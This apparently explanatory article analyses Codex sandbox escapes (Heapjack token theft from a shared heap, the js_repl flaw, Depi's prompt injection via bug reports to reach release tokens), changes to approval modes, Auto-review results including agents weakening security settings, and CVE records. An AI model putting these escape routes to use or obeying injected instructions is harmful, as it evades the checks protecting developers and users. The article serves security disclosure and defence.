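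The sandbox limits only the process inside it. When a helper outside the sandbox carries out a request from that process, the operating system applies the helper's own rights, which cover almost anything the user could do. The boundary is therefore only as strong as the helper's check on each request.

Web browsers use the same arrangement. Calif, a security research company, explains that an attacker who has taken over the process that displays a web page still needs a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. That flaw is usually in something the process is allowed to communicate with, such as a system service.

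### The JavaScript flaw that OpenAI called out of scope

Codex normally starts a new process for each command, so data in memory is lost between commands. An experimental feature called `js_repl` keeps one JavaScript session open, so the model can, for example, load a long test report in one step and filter it in the next.

Daniel Vaughan's *The Codex CLI JavaScript REPL* (2026) explains that the session runs in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Code in the session can call a function that passes a request back to Codex, for example to run a shell command, edit a file or use an MCP server. Any project file that the session imports can call the same function, so a file from a stranger's repository could also send requests to Codex.

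Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes ZDI-26-305, a flaw in a JavaScript environment of this kind. If a user had Codex process a repository containing malicious JavaScript, the code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's rights. The advisory attributes the flaw to a "lack of proper isolation of the sandboxed context". Its severity score is 8.6 out of 10, according to vuln.today's *OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026).

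Peter Girnus and Demeng Chen found the flaw. OpenAI and Zero Day Initiative then disagreed about what should happen to it:

- On 24 February 2026, Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day.
- On 5 March, OpenAI asked for technical clarification, which it received four days later.
- On 6 April, OpenAI said that it had reproduced the behaviour.
- On 13 April, OpenAI rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty programme. Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not accept rewards and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product.
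- On 17 April, Zero Day Initiative told OpenAI that it would publish the flaw as unfixed, and it did so on 28 April.

The advisory does not name the feature, but it was probably `js_repl`. *JavaScript REPL (js_repl)*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, says the feature is off by default, which fits OpenAI's answer. The dates also fit. Codex gained `js_repl` in version 0.100.0, after version 0.95.0 came out on 4 February, so the feature would have been less than three weeks old when OpenAI received the report.

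OpenAI's position is reasonable as a rule for deciding which flaws to pay for, since an experimental feature may change or disappear before many people rely on it. But Zero Day Initiative wanted a fix rather than a reward, and a flaw that exposes few people still needs fixing, even if less urgently.

OpenAI had also shipped `js_repl` in the released program, and since version 0.106.0 users had been able to turn it on from a menu of experimental features. Users who did so agreed to try unfinished software, but had little reason to expect the sandbox to stop working. On 8 April, Daniel Vaughan wrote that `js_repl` ran under the same sandbox limits as shell commands. If `js_repl` was the feature at fault, OpenAI had reproduced an escape from those limits two days earlier.

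It is unclear whether OpenAI later fixed ZDI-26-305. Zero Day Initiative's advisory still listed no fix in June 2026, whereas its advisory for CVE-2026-19591, a flaw in how Codex parsed the arguments of Git commands, noted OpenAI's update. However, OpenAI could have repaired or replaced the code affected by ZDI-26-305 without announcing it.

Zero Day Initiative suggested only one mitigation, which was to restrict use of Codex. If the flaw was in `js_repl`, leaving that feature off would limit users much less.

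### Heapjack and the shared heap

Heapjack involved `node_repl`, a helper in the Codex desktop app, not Codex CLI on its own. Oren Yomtov, who found Overpatch, reported Heapjack at the same time. According to Smith, the desktop app installs the helper without asking the user to opt in.

The helper ran JavaScript in a single Node.js process with two contexts. Each context has its own global variables, so code in one cannot refer to the other's by name. But both store their objects in the same area of memory, the heap.

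The trusted context held a token, a secret string that authorised requests. The other context ran code from the agent. Both could reach the helper's parent process through a pipe, a channel for passing data between processes. When the parent received a request with the right token, it ran the command outside the sandbox.

The parent checked only the token on each request. Node.js has a debugging function that copies the contents of the heap, and the untrusted code could call this function, search the copy for the token and attach the token to its own requests.

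The false assumption was that only trusted code could obtain the token. The parent process ran outside the sandbox, but the token it relied on was in the same memory as the code it had to keep out. Yomtov's diagnosis, that the enforcement was inside the thing being enforced, therefore suits Heapjack better than Overpatch.

Even `read-only` mode, the strictest setting, did not stop this attack. The working-directory flaw and Overpatch had both worked in `workspace-write` mode. The sandbox mode limits what confined code can do directly, but sending a message through an open pipe changes no files and makes no network connection. The parent, which ran outside the sandbox, then did the harmful work. A user who opened a cloned repository in `read-only` mode and asked a question about it could end up running a command chosen by the repository's author.

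OpenAI fixed Heapjack in August 2026, in desktop build 26.818.21641. The Overpatch fix is in Codex CLI, so people who use both programs need to update each.

### Why JavaScript contexts separate code poorly

The vm2 library was also built to confine untrusted JavaScript within a shared process. According to Endor Labs, a software security company, it had so many escapes because trusted and untrusted code shared a heap and JavaScript's built-in objects. Untrusted code could replace a standard function, such as the one that processes each item in a list, and trusted code would run the replacement the next time it called that function.

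vm2's developers tried to prevent this by wrapping shared objects and removing dangerous connections between them. This requires finding every connection, in a language that lets a program change its own basic parts while it runs. Heapjack was simpler because the untrusted code only had to read the shared memory, not trick trusted code into running anything.

Developers still use this kind of isolation because code in the same process can share data directly, without copying it or waiting for another process to respond. Alhamdan and Staicu (2023), who built a tool that looks for escapes from JavaScript sandboxes, describe isolation within a programming language as a lightweight way to restrict untrusted code, but warn that bugs in it can have devastating consequences. In an agent that can run commands on a developer's machine, one such bug may expose everything the developer can access.

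### How Heapjack relates to the earlier report

Heapjack resembles the flaw that Zero Day Initiative published four and a half months earlier. Both let JavaScript escape an environment that should have confined it, and `js_repl` and `node_repl` have similar names and purposes. Daniel Vaughan also describes `js_repl` as running imported files in a "VM context", the kind of boundary that failed in Heapjack.

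It is unclear whether the two flaws are related. Zero Day Initiative's short description of the cause could fit either Heapjack or an escape like those from vm2, which would not involve a token. Different researchers found the flaws. OpenAI said the feature in the earlier report was outside the default product, whereas the desktop app installed `node_repl` automatically.

If the cause was the same, OpenAI had reproduced the problem more than four months before fixing it, and by August could no longer use the excuse that the flaw was outside the default product. If the causes were different, the earlier report was still a good reason to check how other parts of Codex isolated JavaScript. Either way, a vendor that leaves a flaw unfixed because a feature is optional should reconsider that decision when similar code ships to all users.

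### A debugging channel in the temporary folder

OpenAI also used Codex on its own GitHub repository, in an automated job that suggested labels for new bug reports. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse of the security company Depi, writing as Worty and Madder (2026), describe how an attacker could take over this job with a single bug report. Depi's scanning product had flagged the job, but customers who saw the warning assumed it was a false alarm.

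The job put the text of each bug report into Codex's prompt, so anyone who wrote a report could attempt a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Security*, a guide to running Codex in GitHub workflows, explains that by default only people with write access to the repository can start Codex, and advises caution in allowing others to do so. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), OpenAI's job allowed every GitHub user to start it. The job had to accept text from strangers because it labeled their bug reports, but this left the sandbox as the main protection if the model followed a planted instruction.

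In its tests, Depi got Codex to run shell commands this way. The commands ran in the Linux sandbox, which restricted access to the network, files and other processes. But GitHub's runner, the program that manages each job, ran outside the sandbox on the same machine. The runner uses Microsoft's .NET software, which had created debugging pipes in `/tmp`. The sandboxed commands could use these pipes to read the runner's memory and extract two access tokens. The runner still needed these tokens, although Codex's own environment did not contain them.

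Depi then described how an attacker could use the tokens to plant a file in a more privileged build job and eventually publish a malicious version of Codex's npm package. Developers download that package millions of times a month, so such a release could have done far more damage than an attack on one laptop.

Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them control the publishing pipeline for the real package. But SecurityLab reports that Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not confirm that it could publish a malicious release. The later steps also depended on writing to GitHub's build cache, which GitHub had restricted in June 2026 for jobs triggered by untrusted users.

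Depi's test of the escape also differed from the real job in using `workspace-write` mode, while OpenAI's public configuration used `read-only`. The stricter mode might have blocked the pipes because it does not make `/tmp` writable, but Linux can allow a program to write to an existing pipe even in a folder mounted as read-only. The test is good evidence of a weakness in `workspace-write` mode, but the full attack on OpenAI's release remains unproven.

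### What the sandbox promised

OpenAI says the default sandbox blocks the network and typically limits Codex to the workspace, which includes `/tmp` in `workspace-write` mode. A named pipe has a path like an ordinary file, so permission to write in `/tmp` can also cover a pipe there. The network block does not stop Codex from using the pipe, because that requires no network connection.

On a narrow reading, then, the sandbox worked as promised, because OpenAI had not promised to protect a program outside the sandbox that accepts debugging commands through a folder the sandbox leaves writable. But a user would not expect permission to write temporary files to include permission to read another program's memory. The false assumption was that writing in `/tmp` can change only files. Some entries there connect to running programs, and the sandbox does not limit what those programs do in response.

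Depi reported the problem through Bugcrowd, and OpenAI corrected the job's configuration. According to SecurityLab, OpenAI also replaced the Codex agent in the job with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands. This is a better fix than a tighter sandbox because choosing a label requires only reading text, though a malicious bug report may still get the wrong label.

OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000 and was still deciding the final amount in mid-November. The attack has no CVE number. SecurityLab found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the official package and reported that Codex users do not need a separate fix.

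Replacing the agent in OpenAI's own job does not protect other projects that run Codex in GitHub workflows. Their jobs may have the same debugging pipes next to the sandbox. Keeping the default limit on who can start Codex remains an important protection for those projects.

### Repairing the check between processes

It is unclear how OpenAI fixed Heapjack, but running the untrusted JavaScript in its own process would have prevented the theft of the token, because a copy of that process's heap would not have contained it. The helper would have used more memory, and its two parts could no longer have shared objects directly, but these are small drawbacks for a program that can run commands outside the sandbox.

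Separate processes alone are not enough. In Depi's test, Codex's commands and GitHub's runner ran in separate processes, but the commands could still read the runner's memory through the debugging pipes. The administrator of such a machine could turn off these pipes. Codex could also give each sandboxed command a private temporary folder without other programs' pipes, but this would break tools that exchange files through `/tmp`.

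Developers can also avoid needing a secret. If the trusted and untrusted JavaScript had run in separate processes, each with its own pipe to the parent, the parent could have identified the source of each request by its pipe. The runner in a GitHub workflow does need tokens, but a project can limit what they permit, so that an attacker who steals one from a labelling job can't use it to influence a release.

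The receiving process should also check the requested action, because a valid token shows, at best, who sent the request. Heapjack's parent process could have checked each command against the user's sandbox mode and approval policy before running it. In a `read-only` session, the stolen token would then have let the attacker do little that the model could not already do.

This would not suit a helper that legitimately needs to act outside the sandbox. Such a helper can accept a short list of specific operations instead of arbitrary commands. A request to take a screenshot, for example, needs no field for naming a program. The helper must also take its limits from the user's settings. Taking them from the request was the mistake in Overpatch.

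Checking the request protects against more mistakes than hiding the token, because the check still works after the token has leaked, but the check is harder to write. A receiver that accepts only a few fixed operations can check each one completely. One that accepts any shell command has to work out what the command will do, which Codex had already failed to do for `git show`.

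## How OpenAI changed the default modes and approval rules

The first release of Codex CLI, in April 2025, asked for the user's approval before almost every edit and command. By late 2026, in a project the user trusted, Codex asked mainly when it needed to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI made this change in steps and gave mostly usability reasons for it. No source links any step to a disclosed flaw, although several steps came soon after one.

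### From three modes to two settings

According to OpenAI's README from that spring, users chose one of three modes:

- In suggest mode, the default, Codex could read files but asked before every edit and every other command.
- In auto-edit mode, it could also edit files but still asked before running commands.
- In full-auto mode, it could read, edit and run commands without asking.

Full-auto was supposed to be safe because commands ran without network access and could write only in the working directory and a few other places. But the README described a built-in sandbox only for macOS, and Willison found no others when he searched the code on the day of the release. On Linux, Codex had no sandbox by default, and OpenAI recommended a Docker container with a firewall that allowed connections only to its own API. Windows users had to run Codex in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux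 inside Windows.

Even the macOS sandbox let commands write to `~/.codex`, which holds the user's Codex settings. A command could therefore have changed how Codex behaved the next time it started. The workspace no longer includes that folder.

Each of these modes set both what Codex could touch and when it had to ask. No mode suited someone who wanted Codex to inspect a project on a build server without changing anything, since nobody there can answer a prompt. The Rust version of Codex split these into two settings, the sandbox mode and the approval policy. In June 2025, OpenAI dropped that version's auto-edit policy, which it hardly used, and renamed the policy `unless-allow-listed` to `untrusted`.

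OpenAI also offered presets so that users would not have to work out combinations of settings. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, published on 15 September 2025, OpenAI reduced the choice to read-only, auto and full access. A month later, version 0.47.0 added a warning for users who turned on full access, according to its release notes.

### What a new user gets

By October 2025, Codex started in read-only mode by default and asked before every edit or command, according to OpenAI's guide *Sandbox & approvals* (Sottiaux, 2025). Once the user trusted the folder, Codex switched to the Auto preset.

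OpenAI currently recommends Auto mode for folders under version control and read-only mode for others. Inventive HQ's *Codex Sandbox Modes*, updated in October 2026, describes the same recommendation for version-controlled folders.

A new user who opens a Git repository, trusts it and accepts the recommendation can therefore let Codex work in the project without prompts. In a folder without version control, the same user has to approve everything except reading.

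Checking for version control is a reasonable way to judge whether accidental damage can be undone. But Git can restore only what the user has committed, so OpenAI advises users to commit often and start from a clean state. Git offers little protection against an attacker because it cannot undo an upload or repair a file outside the project.

OpenAI later tightened the defaults for `codex exec`, the command for running Codex from a script. Since version 0.169.0, released on 13 November 2026, the command keeps project configuration and MCP servers off in untrusted folders, even if the script selects `workspace-write`. To save trust in a folder, users must add `--trust`. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists this as a bug fix, which suggests that selecting `workspace-write` was previously enough to load a project's settings.

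### The options OpenAI retired

OpenAI kept the name full-auto but changed what it meant. In April 2025, it meant that Codex never asked for approval. By October, `--full-auto` was shorthand for `workspace-write` with `on-request`, so Codex could ask to leave the sandbox. In March 2026, OpenAI's documentation still used the option as its example of the Auto preset.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI deprecated `--full-auto` in version 0.128.0 and finally removed it in a test build of version 0.152.0. But *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) had already reported the removal on 7 August. The earlier date is more likely, because the change that removed the option has a much lower number than the changes in version 0.149.0. Scripts now have to name a sandbox mode, so a reader can see what a script permits without knowing what `--full-auto` meant when the script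 was written.

The `on-failure` policy ran each command in the sandbox and, if it failed, asked the user whether to rerun it outside. OpenAI deprecated the policy on 12 February 2026, saying in a change preserved in *Agent IDE* that it generally "performs worse than `on-request`". OpenAI wanted to support fewer configurations and make them work better. A command can also fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, such as a broken test, and rerunning it with more permissions would not help. OpenAI removed the policy in a test build on 24 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.11* (2026).

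The most important retirement came in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the `untrusted` policy and the built-in safe-command list. If a user's configuration still contains the old policy, Codex stops with an error instead of silently choosing another. In projects the user has marked as untrusted, Codex now asks before every command unless a rule allows it.

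Removing the list ended flaws like those involving ripgrep, Git and PowerShell, but users' own rules can still cause the same problem.

But some users had deliberately paired `workspace-write` with `untrusted`, and they lost that option. Crosley finds no direct replacement and concludes that `on-request` is less safe in a writable workspace. Users can write rules that make Codex ask about particular commands, but they have to think of those commands in advance.

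OpenAI is also replacing the three sandbox modes with permission profiles. A forum notice, *Codex Permission Profiles*, describes the older modes as coarse and the new profiles as more specific. A profile can let commands edit a project but not read its `.env` files, which often contain passwords. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the feature as a beta. A custom profile can build on the built-in read-only or workspace profile, but not on full access.

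Profiles do not combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex uses the older settings and ignores the user's default profile, unless an administrator requires profiles. A leftover `sandbox_mode` line could therefore cancel a user's ban on reading `.env` files. Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November 2026, fixed cases in which Codex lost existing sandbox restrictions when permissions changed or when a conversation was started from another one.

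### Protected folders and network access

OpenAI introduced the read-only protection inside writable roots one folder and one operating system at a time.

OpenAI made `.git` read-only on macOS on 1 August 2025. On 15 December, it did the same for `.codex`, "in preparation for in-repo configuration support", according to the change's description. The tests for the December change try to write to Codex's project configuration and to a script that Git runs before each commit, and pass only if both attempts fail.

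Linux users did not yet have either protection. For months, `workspace-write` protected `.git` on a Mac but left it writable on Linux. The Linux sandbox then used Landlock, which can allow writing in a folder but cannot block writing in one of its subfolders. OpenAI therefore had to add read-only mounts, which prevent commands from changing a folder.

OpenAI began protecting `.agents` on macOS and Linux in early 2026 but overlooked Windows. A developer noticed the omission while documenting the feature, and OpenAI then added the protection on Windows too. The same setting can therefore offer different protection on each operating system without its maintainers noticing.

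The folders are protected by default. A custom profile that builds on the workspace profile keeps `.codex` read-only unless the user overrides that setting. OpenAI recommends building on an existing profile because a profile written from scratch does not inherit these protections.

According to Vaughan, version 0.150.0, released in late August 2026, made the Linux and Windows sandboxes block access when Codex cannot determine whether a command may access a path, as the macOS sandbox already did. The Linux and Windows sandboxes had previously allowed access in some of these cases.

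The network default has changed least. In April 2025, full-auto blocked network access wherever it ran in a sandbox, and `workspace-write` still blocks it unless the user grants access. In 2025, OpenAI planned to let users choose commands to run automatically with network access once it had more safeguards. Its command rules now make this possible by letting chosen commands run outside the sandbox.

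### The Windows transition

The Auto preset makes sense only if the sandbox works. In September 2025 the native Windows version of Codex still had no sandbox, so users had to choose between constant approval prompts and full access. OpenAI wanted to give them a sandbox that did not require administrator rights, which many people do not have on a work computer.

Wiesen explains that the first design changed the permissions of real folders, which could be slow in a large project. To discourage network use, Codex sent web traffic to an address where nothing answered and put dummy versions of some connection programs ahead of the real ones.

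Even some harmless programs would have ignored these measures, so OpenAI decided that blocking the network properly was worth asking for administrator rights during setup.

| | Unelevated design | Elevated design |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | Not needed | Needed during setup |
| Account that runs commands | The user's own | One of two accounts that Codex creates |
| Limits on writing | A restricted token and folder permissions | The same |
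| Limits on network access | Settings that a program can ignore | Windows Firewall |
| Access for reading | The same as the user's | Setup grants access to commonly used folders |

One Windows account normally cannot read another's personal files, so the setup program has to give the sandbox accounts access to the user's profile folder. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped granting access to `.ssh`, the folder that holds a developer's login keys, because OpenSSH warns when other accounts can read those keys. OpenAI made the change for compatibility, but it also kept the keys away from sandboxed commands.

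The separate accounts are also why a runner starts each command. Codex runs as the real user and could not reliably start a restricted command under a different account.

The elevated design was OpenAI's main one by June, when InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reported on the work.

Wiesen concludes that no single Windows mechanism suited a coding agent, so OpenAI had to combine several. Wiesen adds that securing an agent differs from securing an ordinary application, because the agent has to run whatever tools a developer uses. Making the sandbox stricter breaks more of those tools, but if it is made more compatible it may not stop hostile code, as with the first design's network limits.

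### Auto-review

Even when the sandbox works, Codex needs approval for actions outside it. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second model instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that too many prompts make users less safe. Some users switch to full access, some approve commands they do not understand, and others write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which comes close to turning off the sandbox because a Python program can do almost anything. One person's rules always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with `--yolo`.

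Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Overall, OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often.

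The approval rate of about 99% is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The tests on constructed dangerous cases are more informative. Auto-review denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads. The figure fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far without an attacker, for example by weakening a security setting.

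These figures do not include the most important comparison, how many of the same requests a busy user would have approved. A reviewer that misses one dangerous request in ten is an improvement if people approve nearly everything by the end of the day, but a careful user who sees only a few prompts might do better than the model.

Trębacz and colleagues do not present Auto-review as a guarantee, and OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead it. Giovanni Occhipinti's outside testing, described in *Lessons From Red-teaming Auto-review* (October 2026), also found gaps, several of which OpenAI fixed.

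By default, approval requests still go to the user. Version 0.147.0 added the `--approve-for-me` option, which turns on Auto-review without a change to the configuration file. Users and companies can adapt the reviewer's policy, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. By November 2026, OpenAI had also documented command rules that require fresh approval from a person, for decisions that a user does not want to delegate.

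### Limits that users cannot override

An individual can undo any of these defaults with one option, but company administrators can set limits, called "requirements", that employees cannot remove. In December 2025, OpenAI added the ability to restrict which approval policies are permitted. Since version 0.138.0, administrators have also been able to list the permission profiles that users may select, and Codex rejects any other profile.

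OpenAI (2026) uses requirements to enforce its internal ban on full access. Codex can fetch only OpenAI's stored copies of web pages. Commands can connect to approved sites without a prompt, but cannot connect to one text-sharing site. The same requirements apply in the terminal, the desktop app and code editors.

For convenience, OpenAI's example configuration also makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, so a command run in one project can change all the others there. The working-directory flaw allowed similar damage, but in this case OpenAI chose the wider boundary and the model cannot change it.

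OpenAI relies on logs in place of some approval prompts. Codex can log users' requests, approval decisions and blocked connections. When OpenAI's security software flags unusual activity, a model examines these logs to work out what the user wanted and what Codex was trying to do, then passes its analysis to the security team. This helps the company investigate incidents but does not prevent harmful actions.

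### Whether disclosed flaws prompted the changes

| Change | Date | Related flaw or report |
|---|---|---|
| `.git` becomes read-only on macOS | 1 August 2025 | OpenAI had repaired the apply_patch symlink flaw two days earlier |
| `.codex` becomes read-only on macOS | 15 December 2025 | OpenAI had fixed the `CODEX_HOME` flaw in August |
| OpenAI deprecates `on-failure` | 12 February 2026 | OpenAI had fixed GitPwned eight days earlier |
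| OpenAI releases Auto-review | April 2026 | OpenAI rejected the report of a JavaScript sandbox escape that month |
| OpenAI retires `untrusted` and the safe-command list | 20 August 2026 | The same release fixed Overpatch |
| Linux and Windows sandboxes block paths that Codex cannot evaluate | Late August 2026 | OpenAI had fixed Overpatch one release earlier |
| `codex exec` ignores project settings in untrusted folders | 13 November 2026 | Researchers had criticised the trust prompt in February |

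The timing alone proves little, since OpenAI releases new versions of Codex every few days and researchers reported flaws throughout this period. OpenAI gave other reasons for several changes. It said it protected `.codex` because it was about to add project configuration, retired `on-failure` because it worked poorly, and built Auto-review and the Windows sandbox to reduce prompts.

The removal of the safe-command list is the change most plausibly connected to earlier flaws. The list had caused at least three of them, and each fix had made its rules more complicated. OpenAI mentions none of this in the description Crosley quotes, so the connection is a guess.

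### Fewer prompts and a more important sandbox

The case for fewer prompts is strong. Frequent prompts led even some OpenAI employees, who presumably understood the risk better than most users, to allow every Python command and give up much of the protection. A prompt also shows only the text of a command, which may not reveal what other programs it will start. In the GitPwned demonstration, approving the download would have seemed reasonable, but doing so let the attack continue.

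However, about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's example ran without review by a person or a model, so no second control would catch a mistake in the sandbox's boundary. With the working-directory flaw, a user of the `untrusted` policy might have noticed the wrong folder because most commands triggered a prompt, whereas the Auto preset would have shown that user no prompt.

Prompts would have done less against other escapes. Overpatch used a file edit that Codex treated as part of the workspace, and Heapjack sent its requests to a helper that did not ask the user. Restoring a prompt for every command would therefore have interrupted users often and stopped only some of the attacks. A second technical limit, such as an administrator's network policy or a container without valuable credentials, would reduce the damage without depending on the user's attention.

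The trade-off is worst for people whose machines cannot run the sandbox. Before version 0.149.0, they could combine `danger-full-access` with `untrusted`, and Codex would ask before running commands outside its safe list. Under full access, `on-request` no longer gives them those prompts, because commands have no sandbox boundary to cross. They can write rules for particular commands or rely on a container, but any command not covered by a rule runs with all the permissions of the account or container.

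## Where the flaws and fixes are recorded

Codex CLI may announce a newer version, but the user has to install it, and a running session keeps the old version until someone restarts it (Rapoport, 2026, *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*). The command `codex --version` shows which version is installed. Finding out whether that version is safe is harder, because no single public list covers all the known flaws.

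### The flaws by version

The rows list the flaws in the order they became public, as far as the dates are known. Version numbers refer to Codex CLI unless the row names the desktop app.

| Flaw | Identifier | Issuer | Affected versions | Fixed version | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ripgrep options | CVE-2025-54558 | MITRE | Before 0.9.0 | 0.9.0 | 25 July 2025 |
| Symlinks in file edits | CVE-2025-55345 | JFrog | Before 0.12.0 | 0.12.0 | 13 August 2025 |
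| Working directory | CVE-2025-59532 | GitHub | 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | 0.39.0 | 19 September 2025 |
| Redirected `CODEX_HOME` | CVE-2025-61260 | MITRE | Before 0.23.0 | 0.23.0 | Late 2025, CVE record on 14 April 2026 |
| Inner PowerShell commands | None | None | From 0.44.0, before 0.72.0 | 0.72.0 | 12 December 2025 |
| Project settings that start programs or redirect model traffic | None | None | Not stated | Partly fixed by May 2026 | 20 January 2026 |
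| JavaScript sandbox escape | ZDI-26-305 | Zero Day Initiative | Not stated | None announced | 28 April 2026 |
| Programs started by `/diff` | None | None | Before 0.136.0 | 0.136.0 | By 18 June 2026 |
| Lapsed bans on reading files | None | None | Before 0.136.0 | 0.136.0 | By 18 June 2026 |
| A repository's own `pwsh` program | Aikido's own number | Aikido | Before 0.136.0 | 0.136.0 | Not stated |
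| `git show` (GitPwned) | WS-2026-0013 | Mend | Before 0.95.0 | 0.95.0 | 20 July 2026 |
| PowerShell stop-parsing token | CVE-2026-19591 | OpenAI | 0.72.0 to 0.130.0 | 0.131.0 | 1 September 2026 |
| Git file-system monitor | CVE-2026-19592 | OpenAI | Before 0.131.0 | 0.131.0 | 1 September 2026 |
| Git filters | CVE-2026-19593 | OpenAI | Desktop app only | 26.519.22136 on macOS, 26.519.21041 on Windows | 1 September 2026 |
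| Location of Git hooks | CVE-2026-19590 | OpenAI | Desktop app only | The same versions | 1 September 2026 |
| Overpatch | None | None | Before 0.149.0 | 0.149.0 | 15 September 2026 |
| Heapjack | None | None | Desktop app before the fixed build | 26.818.21641 | 15 September 2026 |

Depi's attack on OpenAI's GitHub job is not in the table because updating Codex would not have prevented it.

The highest fixed version in any CVE record for Codex CLI is 0.131.0. A user who relied on CVEs alone could stop updating at that version and still have the `/diff`, `pwsh` and Overpatch flaws. Even 0.149.0 is no longer recent enough, because OpenAI's 0.170.0 release fixed cases where sandbox restrictions were lost.

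### How OpenAI came to issue CVEs

The CVE programme authorises certain organisations to assign CVE numbers. In 2025, organisations other than OpenAI assigned the numbers for flaws in Codex CLI. JFrog assigned one to the flaw its own researcher had found, and MITRE assigned two. GitHub assigned the number for the working-directory flaw, although OpenAI wrote the advisory and published it on GitHub.

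OpenAI could assign its own CVE numbers by 20 November 2025, the date of its CVE assignment policy, but it is unclear exactly when it gained that right. OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign a CVE to an exploitable and important flaw in software it distributes, provided that someone outside its normal internal security process found it. The policy excludes misconfigurations, extra layers of defence and undesirable model behaviour such as jailbreaks. If OpenAI's own staff find a serious flaw, a release can therefore fix it without any CVE appearing.

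OpenAI was using this right by June 2026, when it issued a CVE for its Atlas browser, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026). It seems to have issued its first CVE for a Codex product on 6 July. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) describes how the macOS desktop app automatically loaded images from web addresses in the model's answers. A prompt injection could make the model put a secret in such an address, and loading the image would send the secret to the attacker. On 1 September, OpenAI published the four CVEs in the table, two of which cover Codex CLI. It does not appear to have issued any more for Codex since.

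These records are more useful than most of the earlier ones. OpenAI's CVE record for the stop-parsing flaw lists the affected versions of each product, the conditions for an attack and what people should do until they can update.

OpenAI followed other parts of its policy less closely. It had said it would often reserve a CVE number early, after confirming a flaw and starting on a fix. But it reserved the number for the stop-parsing flaw on 12 August, ten weeks after Zero Day Initiative formally reported the flaw and probably almost three months after the fix. OpenAI had also promised that public CVE entries would link to its advisories, but the entry for the stop-parsing flaw links only to the code change, and the entry for the image flaw links to a general page about Codex.

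### Entries that a scanner cannot use

Many companies check their software with a scanner that compares installed packages with entries in a database. The scanner can match a package to an entry only if the entry gives the package's name and a range of versions.

MITRE reserved the CVE number for the `CODEX_HOME` flaw in September 2025 but did not publish the record until April 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI's fix. The record's product and version fields contain only "n/a", although its description names both. Two days after publication, GitHub reviewed its own entry for the flaw. GCVE's copy of that entry, *GHSA-xrxf-jgv3-qmrm* (2026), names the npm package but repeats the mistake about version 0.23.0. The software security company Mend had listed the flaw with the correct fixed version since 30 November 2025, so its customers could have received a warning more than four months before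 anyone who waited for the CVE record.

The ripgrep flaw is harder for a scanner to detect. GitHub's entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-q6hp-29g8-7j6j* (2025), lists no affected package, so a scanner that relies on it can't match the flaw to Codex. The US National Vulnerability Database, which often adds such details, has deferred its analysis.

A database's list of advisories for a package may omit a flaw that the database records elsewhere. As of June 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Openai/Codex package* contained only two entries, both for the working-directory flaw, although GitLab had a separate page for the `CODEX_HOME` flaw.

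OpenAI's GitHub advisory of September 2025 worked well by comparison. The advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), gave the fixed versions of both the terminal program and the editor extension. OpenAI published it one day after committing the fix, whereas users waited more than three months for the CVE records on the flaws fixed in version 0.131.0.

### Fixes found only in release notes

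Rapoport and the research team at the security company Backslash looked for fixes that had no CVE. They searched the notes for all 14 stable releases from 0.128.0 (30 April 2026) to 0.141.0 (18 June) for words such as "sandbox", "approval" and "token", then read the code changes behind the most promising results. Their table has 12 entries, covering 18 code changes in seven of the releases.

The clearest flaw involved `/diff`, a command that shows what has changed in a project. Codex ran Git to find the changes, and Git started programs named in the repository's settings, including a file-system monitor. OpenAI had an internal security ticket for this flaw and fixed it in 0.136.0. However, OpenAI's CVE record for the monitor flaw lists 0.131.0 as safe, so a user who relied on the record and upgraded only to that version could still have started an attacker's monitor program by using `/diff`.

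Rapoport warns about cloned repositories as well as copied ones, which is too broad because an ordinary clone leaves out `.git/config`.

Another fix, in version 0.141.0, concerned hooks that can inspect and block a tool's result. Earlier versions could record that a hook had blocked a result but still pass it to the script that had asked for it. If a company used such a hook to enforce a rule, its logs could have shown that the rule worked when it had not.

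Rapoport also reports that before 0.136.0, commands such as `cat` and `ls` ran outside the file-system sandbox because Codex classified them as safe. This supports Fogel's account of the safe-command list over OpenAI's, but does not settle the disagreement, because Rapoport paraphrases this part of the code change without quoting it.

Backslash's 12 entries should not all be counted as proven vulnerabilities. As a security company, Backslash has a commercial interest in finding many problems, and it chose what to include and assigned no severity scores. One entry mainly reorganises how Codex stores login details, partly to get around a size limit in Windows, and Rapoport acknowledges that users could already choose encrypted storage. Only one entry cites an internal security ticket.

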